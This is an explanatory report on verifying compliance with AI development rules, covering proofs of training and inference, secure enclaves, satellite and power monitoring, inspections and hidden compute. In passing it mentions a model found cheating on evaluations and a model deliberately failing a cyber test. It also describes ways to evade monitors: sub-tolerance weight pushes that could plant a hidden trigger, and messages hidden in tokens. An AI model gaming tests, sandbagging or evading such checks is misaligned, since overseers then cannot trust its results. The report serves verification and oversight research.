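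The trusted computers are the hardest part to arrange. The developer may fear that its weights will leak from the monitor's computers, and the monitor can't be sure what the developer's computers ran. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss re-running parts of a workload in a data centre that both sides trust, and call this a tall order. They have rival states in mind, but a developer and a small auditor might manage with one locked rack of machines that both have inspected.

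The monitor also has to check the start of the run. If the first checkpoint already contained secretly trained weights, every later segment could still match. The two sides can prevent this by generating the initial weights from a random number that they choose together.

### What a numerical tolerance can hide

Recomputation is difficult because computers don't always give the same answer. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and even a single server may split them differently depending on how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000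 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies.

The trusted computers therefore have to accept a checkpoint that is close enough. If W is the developer's checkpoint and W′ is the recomputed one, the segment passes if the distance between them is below a tolerance τ:

‖W − W′‖ < τ.

The monitor can set the tolerance τ by repeating honest runs on every permitted kind of chip and measuring how far apart the results are. Longer segments need a larger τ because small differences grow as training continues.

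Suppose τ is 1% of the distance the weights normally move in one segment. Every recomputation starts from the developer's own checkpoint, so a dishonest developer could push the weights by just under τ in each of the 1,000 segments and pass every comparison. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out because they point in random directions, but deliberate pushes in one direction would add up to roughly ten segments' worth of movement, which might be enough to teach the model a hidden trigger. A monitor could look for this by checking whether the small mismatches in different segments point the same way.

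Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order can remove the problem for inference, the ordinary use of a trained model. According to *DiFR*, such software gives identical results as long as the model, program and chip stay the same. If developers used similar software for training, the monitor could demand an exact match, but it would then need the same kind of chip as the developer.

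### From proof-of-learning to proofs about training data

Researchers first proposed this kind of check mainly to settle who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues suggested that a developer could prove it had trained a model by producing the checkpoints and data from the run, which a thief with only the final weights would lack. Their verifier recomputes the steps where the weights changed most, since a forger is likely to need a few large jumps. Other researchers soon constructed false training histories that passed the check and took less computation than real training. The problem was still unsolved in 2025, when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues) listed tests for code and data designed to fool partial recomputation among the research that verification still needed.

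Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the idea to rules on large training runs. In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold in memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer then has to provide a training record showing how those weights were produced. A snapshot that fits no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared one, so the scheme can test whether the developer has declared every run, which the developer's own checkpoints can't do. It works only if inspectors can reach a fair sample of all the chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory.

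*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check which data a developer used to train a model. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen, and the effect then fades. A monitor can therefore test whether the checkpoint saved after a segment of training does unusually well on the examples the developer says it used in that segment. This requires running the model but not retraining it. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, which leaves a forger less freedom. The paper reports that its tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The test on listed examples is less useful for detecting unlisted ones, particularly if there are only a few.

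None of these methods is ready for routine use on the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. Many of the other proposals are still only designs.

### Checking a model's replies by running it again

Checking inference is easier than checking training, because a reply takes far less computing than a training run and the monitor can check each reply separately. The tests described earlier compare the overall pattern of replies from two services, while *DiFR* checks individual replies. The software generates a model's random choices from a number called the seed, so those choices are predictable if both sides know the seed.

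To choose the next token, the model gives every possible token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. A monitor with the same model and seed can calculate the same totals, except for rounding errors, and measure

gap = highest total − total of the token the developer reported.

If the monitor's software would have chosen the same token, the gap is zero. If the highest total is 14.2 and the reported token's is 14.1, rounding is a likely explanation, but a total of 9 for the reported token would be suspicious. The monitor averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with the results of honest runs.

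In the *DiFR* experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the developer was honest. *DiFR* set its thresholds so that at most 1% of honest batches would raise an alarm. With about 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one whose weights had been compressed to four bits. When only the model's stored intermediate results were compressed to eight bits, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The developer does no extra computation. The monitor can process a finished reply in one go, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so re-running a 1% sample might add about 0.3% to the computation needed for inference.

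These results depend on what the monitor accepts as honest. When the researchers accepted replies from two kinds of chip for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic test missed a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens and a bug that chose one token in a hundred at random from the two most likely. Giving more weight to rare large gaps largely solved this, as did using the same hardware as the developer. One common software package differed from the others by about as much as the eight-bit compression did. The researchers left it out of the honest group because a tolerance wide enough to allow it could also have hidden the compression.

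Someone who controls the server could hide a message in the tokens that can differ without raising suspicion. If 2% of tokens can differ, and each can be either of two words, a million tokens could carry about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. That is enough to leak a password but far too little for a large model's weights.

In other methods, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each reply, and the monitor re-runs the model and checks its activations against the fingerprint. One such method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. *DiFR* also tests a fingerprint of its own, which needed two tokens to detect four-bit compression. On the hardest comparison, this fingerprint used about 7 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC at the same accuracy.

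A fingerprint shows that the right model can produce these activations from this text. It doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write anything, run the right model over it and save a genuine fingerprint. This wouldn't help a company trying to save money, since it would still have to run the full model, but it would help someone who had tampered with a reply.

A monitor can also check part of the calculation without re-running the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree, then reveals the ones along randomly chosen paths through the network. The paper reports that making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for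 a full proof with an earlier system, zkLLM. But the paths cover only a small part of the calculation, so a change confined to a few numbers could go undetected, and each check reveals some of the model's weights to the monitor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A monitor with neither the weights nor a trusted computer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, in which the developer proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the statement is that the model behind a published commitment gives a particular reply to a particular prompt.

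Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take far less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the developer says that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Recalculating C in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a list r of 4,096 random numbers and check whether

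A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that the numbers in r come from a large enough range and the developer fixed C before learning them.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole calculation. The developer commits to the intermediate numbers, and its software derives the random challenges from a hash of those commitments, so the developer can't choose the numbers to suit the challenges. The answers form a file that anyone can check later. To keep the weights secret, the developer masks its answers with random numbers.

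On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a system of this kind developed with outside cryptographers. Anthropic writes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. It tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles many requests together.

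Sable, another new system, makes different compromises. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) compares it with FlashProve in detail. The FlashProve figures in the table come from Solberg, Infobae and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion parameters |
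| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
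| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default one token, the likeliest to come next; optionally every token, by a looser standard | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

The two overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, while Solberg measured Sable against his own software. In its present form, Sable is unsuitable for a secret model, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. It could still help an auditor confirm that a company is serving a public model unchanged.

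At these prices, a developer would probably prove only a sample of its replies. If proofs cost 72 to 94 times as much as inference, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the bill. The developer would have to commit to all its replies before the monitor drew the sample. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for the replies it expected to prove.

A larger obstacle is that both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Converting a model to whole numbers slightly changes its behavior. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The proof covers only the converted model, so the developer has to serve that model to its users.

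The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, a risk that this version of FlashProve doesn't address. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

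Safety monitors could most immediately use these proofs to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested. If the test replies and the public replies carry proofs for the same commitment, they came from the same weights. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report considers proving which version is running both feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect tampering themselves. Developers could prove test results in the same way. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) combined proofs for a set of test questions into one certificate tied to a hash of the weights. However, UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve.

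Proofs about training are less developed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update to the weights, usually for training that adjusts only a small part added to a fixed model. If proving a full training run cost 50 times as much as the run, a $100 million run would cost $5 billion to prove. Cheaper proofs establish only one property of the training. For example, a developer can prove that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor, at a cost that doesn't depend on the length of the run. This proof shows how well the model performs but not what data it was trained on.

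*zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured a zero-knowledge proof of training on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one 512-token challenge took between 16 and 131 seconds, and committing to the weights took about two minutes per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters would take more than 13 hours.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave avoids most of this cost by relying on hardware instead of mathematics. It is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data which the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to let a monitor with a secret test examine a developer's secret model:

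1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a report of what software it loaded, together with the key. This is the hardware attestation.
2. The developer and the monitor each check the signature and confirm that the software is the version they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the monitor does the same with its test code and questions.
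4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, then runs the test in an isolated area.
5. It releases one combined score. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The developer can later serve the model from an enclave too. Each reply then comes with a signed statement that the model has the same hash as the tested one. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the monitor never sees the weights. A test could be designed to leak part of the weights through its score, but a percentage with two decimal places can carry only about 13 bits per run.

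A monitor that receives only a single score also can't tell whether cheating, refusals or broken tasks affected it. METR, for example, found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining the model's attempts. The enclave could run an agreed program that counts such cases, or the developer could release a few transcripts that the monitor's code selects at random.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Its speed was 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At that speed, one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests with a budget of 10 million tokens would take about two months. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the ordinary GPU. Most of this 48-fold difference came from the lack of a GPU, and the enclave itself only slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues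 expect that suitable GPUs might reduce the cost to as little as five times that of ordinary inference, but in 2025 a protected workload could not run across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

The small enclave also lowered the score. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. A monitor testing for dangerous abilities would have to treat such a score as a lower bound on the full model's abilities, even though the chip's signature on it is genuine.

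The signature is only as reliable as the chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves. These attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer being checked may own the building where the chip is. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. But this would make the secrets less safe, because breaking one enclave would be enough to leak them.

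Small practical trials have begun. Schnabl and colleagues mention a 2023 evaluation by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying data without seeing it, but say that it lacked generality and reproducibility. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes working with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on grey-box tests of hidden weights. Tinfoil is describing its own product, so its account is better evidence that the method is being tried than that it works. Developers also have their own reasons to invest in enclaves, such as protecting their weights and their users' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on tools of this kind for both purposes.

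### False records and undeclared copies

These methods show that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, or that given code ran on given inputs. They can't show that the record was true in the first place. If an employee writes that a safety review took place when it didn't, the commitment shows only that the statement hasn't changed since. A proof that a model scored 3% on a cyber test is still valid if the test used a weak harness or the model deliberately failed.

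These proofs also can't show that a training record is the only one. A developer could train one model on forbidden data and a second on permitted data, then commit only to the second. Every recomputed segment would match. For a public product, the monitor can catch this by comparing the final training checkpoint with the commitment used in the proofs attached to public replies. This wouldn't help if the developer used the first model only inside the company and never attached proofs to its outputs.

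A monitor has to verify that declared uses of computing are what the developer says, and also that there are no large undeclared uses. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. Hashes, recomputation, proofs and enclaves address the first, as long as the developer cooperates. They can help with the second only as part of compute accounting. If a developer proves exactly how it used 90 million hours of chip time but owned enough chips for 150 million, 60 million hours remain unexplained. The monitor has to get the total available chip time from evidence outside the developer's own records.

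## Checking data centres from a distance and on short visits

A developer's total chip time depends on how many chips it owns or rents, where they are and how many hours they ran. A developer might state that it controls 71,000 advanced chips, all at one site, and that it has carried out no training runs anywhere except those it has declared. Large machines need power and cooling, so a monitor can collect some evidence of the chips' number and location without the developer's help. The monitor will find it harder to establish what the chips did, because a finished training run leaves hardly any physical trace.

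Most research on these checks is about rival states monitoring each other. Someone monitoring a company doesn't have the help of an intelligence agency, but a company also has fewer ways to hide than a state does. It buys its chips from a few suppliers and usually gets its electricity from a utility that bills it for what it uses.

### Satellite images, electricity and sales records

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts can recognise in ordinary optical images of sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The main halls are very large buildings, often with flat, pale roofs. Backup generators stand beside them in regular rows, and cooling towers appear as clusters of big round fans. A building of similar size with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Commercial images cost from about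 $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, a small monitoring organisation could buy monthly images of a five-square-kilometre campus for about $900 a year.

The report compared images with company announcements for two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. A monitor can therefore use images to check when a developer really built something. Images are less useful for working out what is inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can hardly tell from above how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images don't show chips but thinks they allow rough estimates of a site's capacity.

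Satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that many developers have used for training. The number is probably nearer 7,000, because cooling and other equipment also use power.

Thermal images can reveal a data centre disguised as another kind of site, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Wasil and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy it would be to detect a data centre on the seabed. But Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres,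 so their staff could reveal a secret one.

Electricity supply records show how much power a site uses, but not what for. Climate simulations can use as much power as AI training, so detection based on power use could raise false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often it does. Small training runs don't stand out. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings also use.

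A monitor can start from chip sales records instead of from buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. A monitor can also compare a company's purchases with the chips it can show inspectors. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Such a gap doesn't show where the missing chips went, and chips sold through intermediaries may never be recorded under the final owner's name.

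Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending the challenge, the chip is at most 300 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. However, Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by having another computer near the server send the reply.

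### Counting, sealing and metering on site

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the developer's list. They need to look for a random sample of the listed chips, to see whether any are missing, and look up the chips in a random sample of racks, to see whether any are undeclared. If a developer has secretly moved 7,000 of 71,000 listed chips, a random check of 29 listed chips has a 95% chance of including a missing one. Somebody could copy a serial number onto another chip, so researchers are studying ways to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences.

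The count is only valid for the day of the visit. Tamper-evident seals, which nuclear inspectors use on containers, show whether anyone has opened a cabinet since. But technicians in a busy data centre would often have to break the seals to replace failed parts. Cameras could record what the technicians took out and put in. Inspectors can also visit during construction to check the building against its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites to rule out hidden rooms and pipes.

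Power meters indicate how hard the chips are working. A few standard meters can cover a whole site, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Meters on individual chips avoid this problem, although fitting them may mean redesigning the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Network taps record a sample of the data moving between servers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so traffic that doesn't fit the declared work could reveal a secret training run. A tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the developer shares the key. It also misses traffic inside a server, and Baker and colleagues write that tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware.

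The table compares the methods. Ansari uses "near-term" for mechanisms that need engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" for plausible ideas without a working prototype.

| Method | What it measures | Main error or gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | Chips and their use are invisible; small sites look ordinary | In use; Baker and colleagues regard images as a supplement only |
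| Thermal images | Waste heat | A developer can bury or disperse the heat | Deployable for coarse detection (Ansari) |
| Electricity supply | Power use of a whole site | Other heavy computing looks similar | Deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI (Ansari) |
| Sales and trade records | Chips made, sold and shipped | Smuggling and resale | Trade data deployable; full chip registry near-term (Ansari) |
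| Location by signal delay | Greatest possible distance from a known server | Stolen keys | Near-term; tamper-resistant versions require R&D (Ansari) |
| Visits and chip counts | Number and identity of chips | Hidden rooms; no view between visits | Deployable (Ansari) |
| Cameras | Removal of equipment between visits | Blind spots; tampering | Possible immediately, given physical access (Scher and Thiergart) |
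| Power sensors near chips | How hard chips are working | Converting power into computation | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Network taps | Sample of traffic between chips or servers | Encryption; incomplete coverage | Suitable devices and analysis still needed (Baker and colleagues) |
| Counters inside chips | Operations performed | Tampering with the chip's software | Requires R&D: 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) |

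A monitor could therefore start counting chips now, but it would have to wait years for a trustworthy record of what they were used for. Short-notice visits have the same limitation. A developer with a day's warning would struggle to remove 7,000 chips, which fill about 900 servers weighing more than 100 kg each, but it could stop a secret training run and encrypt the files in minutes.

### Inspections that protect secrets

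Developers will be reluctant to let inspectors move freely through their data centres, because the layout of the network and the cooling may be valuable to competitors. Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty lets any member state request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it can have five days in total to prepare. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

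The treaty's rules on managed access let the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Staff may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The two sides agree where the inspectors will go, and the host may ask them to enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose at random. The host can limit chemical analysis to testing whether a sample contains a substance on the treaty's lists. If it keeps the inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion in another way.

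An inspection of a data centre could follow the same pattern. The developer covers its screens and network equipment and leads the inspectors along an agreed route through every hall. The inspectors use random numbers drawn that morning to pick racks. A handheld reader compares each serial number with the declared list and shows only a green or red light. A power meter reports only whether a hall's power use was within 2% of the declared figure.

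Both sides have to trust these yes-or-no devices. The inspectors may fear that the developer has rigged a device to show green, and the developer may fear that it secretly records the network. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Inspectors could read the logs on site, under supervision, so the devices never need to transmit anything.

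Covers can also hide chips. One of Nvidia's rack-sized GB200 systems holds 72 chips, so a covered area with room for ten racks could contain 720. Those racks would need more than a megawatt of power, and enough cooling to remove the heat. A developer that won't lift the cover could instead let inspectors measure the power cables and cooling pipes that run behind it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence that states will accept such rules than that the rules catch cheats. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so states had tested the procedure only in exercises.

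### What 10% of a site's power could train

Suppose a monitor has metered a site that uses 100 MW. An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers, network and cooling. The site can therefore run about

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips.

The monitor matches 90% of the power to declared work and can't explain the rest. The missing 10 MW could run about 7,000 chips. Each can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden chips could perform

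7,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It is also above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The monitor has explained nine-tenths of the power but still can't rule out a secret model on the scale of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It could rule out a run ten times as large at that site in the same period. But training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023.

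The result depends on the chips, the size of the site and the accuracy of the metering. For Nvidia's newer B200 chip, the assumed values in the table are 2 kilowatts per chip in total and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Site and chips | Share of power unexplained | Power available to a secret run | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, H100 | 10% | 10 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 MW, B200 | 10% | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
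| 100 MW, H100 | 1% | 1 MW | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 MW, H100 | 10% | 100 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 MW, H100 | 1% | 10 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ |

A site ten times as large needs metering ten times as accurate to rule out the same secret run. Companies are now building sites of 1,000 MW, such as Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, where a 1% error could leave 10 MW unaccounted for. Training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast, could double all the figures in the last column.

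Better electricity meters won't solve the whole problem, because ordinary billing meters are already accurate to about 1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from working out what the chips did with the power. Baker and colleagues describe three approaches. The monitor can estimate the number of operations from the power used, check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work, or calculate how much chip time that work should have taken:

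chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

A dishonest developer can hide work by understating utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a developer reports 35% utilisation for a declared run that achieved 40%. The run needed only 35/40, or 87.5%, of the chip-hours claimed, which leaves 12.5% for secret work, more than the missing 10% in the example. The electricity readings look normal because the chips were busy the whole time.

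The monitor could assume that every run is highly efficient, but then an honest developer with inefficient software couldn't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could help such a developer reach the assumed efficiency. Recomputing a segment of the declared run on similar chips would also show roughly how long the work should take. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the operations used to train a model, won't be enough. The utilisation example supports this, because the totals look right if the monitor accepts the developer's efficiency figure.

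### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues looked for combinations of methods that could withstand a state determined to cheat. They propose six layers:

1. security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
2. network taps
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, together with recomputation of declared work
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
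6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each full layer would have to let a monitor determine whether the declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared chips. A violator will look for the one that the monitor is worst at determining. If a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a secret site, a well-informed violator will build a secret site, and better power meters at the declared site won't make the violator easier to catch.

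Searching for secret sites in several independent ways would increase a violator's risk of being caught, because the violator would have to evade every search. Searches that all start from the same incomplete list of chips would not add to the risk in this way.

Layers can also depend on the same supplier. A chip maker that helps a developer cheat could falsify the records inside its chips, but not the readings of a power meter from another manufacturer. A developer would also need engineers to defeat the chips' security, and one of them may tell a monitor.

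None of the technical layers is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and current chips are a poor starting point. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Fixing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic about the timing and concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort to install special-purpose devices and build a data centre that both sides trust.

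A small monitor checking one company can't count on an intelligence agency or make a chip maker change its designs. For now it would have to rely mostly on people and on simple versions of the third layer, such as electricity bills and meters.

### Iraq before 1991 and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. It did some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. It also built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which it never declared.

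Iraq's enrichment programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept a team of inspectors out of a military base near Fallujah and fired warning shots. The inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Checking the declared fuel more often or measuring it more precisely would not have exposed the plant at Tarmiya.

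In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. A state that joins has to declare activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium, which may remain for years after the work has stopped. The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets.

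The wider declarations have had some effect. South Korea's protocol came into force in 2004, and that year it disclosed that scientists at a government laboratory had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, so a state with something to hide may stay out.

A similar agreement for AI would require developers to declare not only their data centres but also the supplies and services a secret one would need. These might include chPurchases of chips and cooling equipment, electricity contracts, and computing power rented from other companies. An inspector who found an order for 20 MW of cooling at a site with 10 MW of declared servers could ask to inspect the building next door. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) devotes one group of its 28 mechanisms to covert projects. Interviews would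 also be useful, since data centres involve many people outside AI research who could reveal an undeclared site, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives ventilation technicians and hardware vendors as examples.

AI inspectors would have nothing as good as the uranium traces. Once a training run is over, staff can delete the records and put the chips to lawful use the same day. Inspectors who visited a month later might find an undeclared building but no evidence of what happened in it.

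### Training spread over small clusters

Iraq's enrichment plant was large, but a developer may be able to divide a training run among many small clusters, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. The clusters periodically exchange and combine their changes to the model's weights. A full set of changes is as large as the weights themselves, or about 800 gigabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. A cluster could send it in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the clusters exchange changes only a few times a day, they hardly slow each other down, although the model may learn less from each step.

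Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Although these models are small compared with the leading ones, Scher and Thiergart expect that violators of an agreement against large training runs would use such methods, and that monitors might have to watch clusters as small as about 5,000 chips.

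If the 7,000 hidden chips from the earlier example were split among 14 buildings of 500 chips each, every building would use about 0.7 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training requires less computing power, searching for hidden sites will stop working before other controls do. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

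This is a strong reason to track chips instead of buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Suppose a supplier's records show that a developer bought a million chips, and 7,000 of them are missing from its declared sites. If the monitor picks chips at random from the supplier's records and asks to see each one, about 430 checks give it a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The number of checks is the same whether the missing chips are in one building or fourteen.

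The method is only as reliable as the sales records. The 7,000 chips are about one in 2,900 of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, and 3.4 million outside China belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A developer could buy chips from one of those owners without appearing in the manufacturer's records. It could also rent them from several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The monitor would also need the cloud companies' records, and it may not know about every company.

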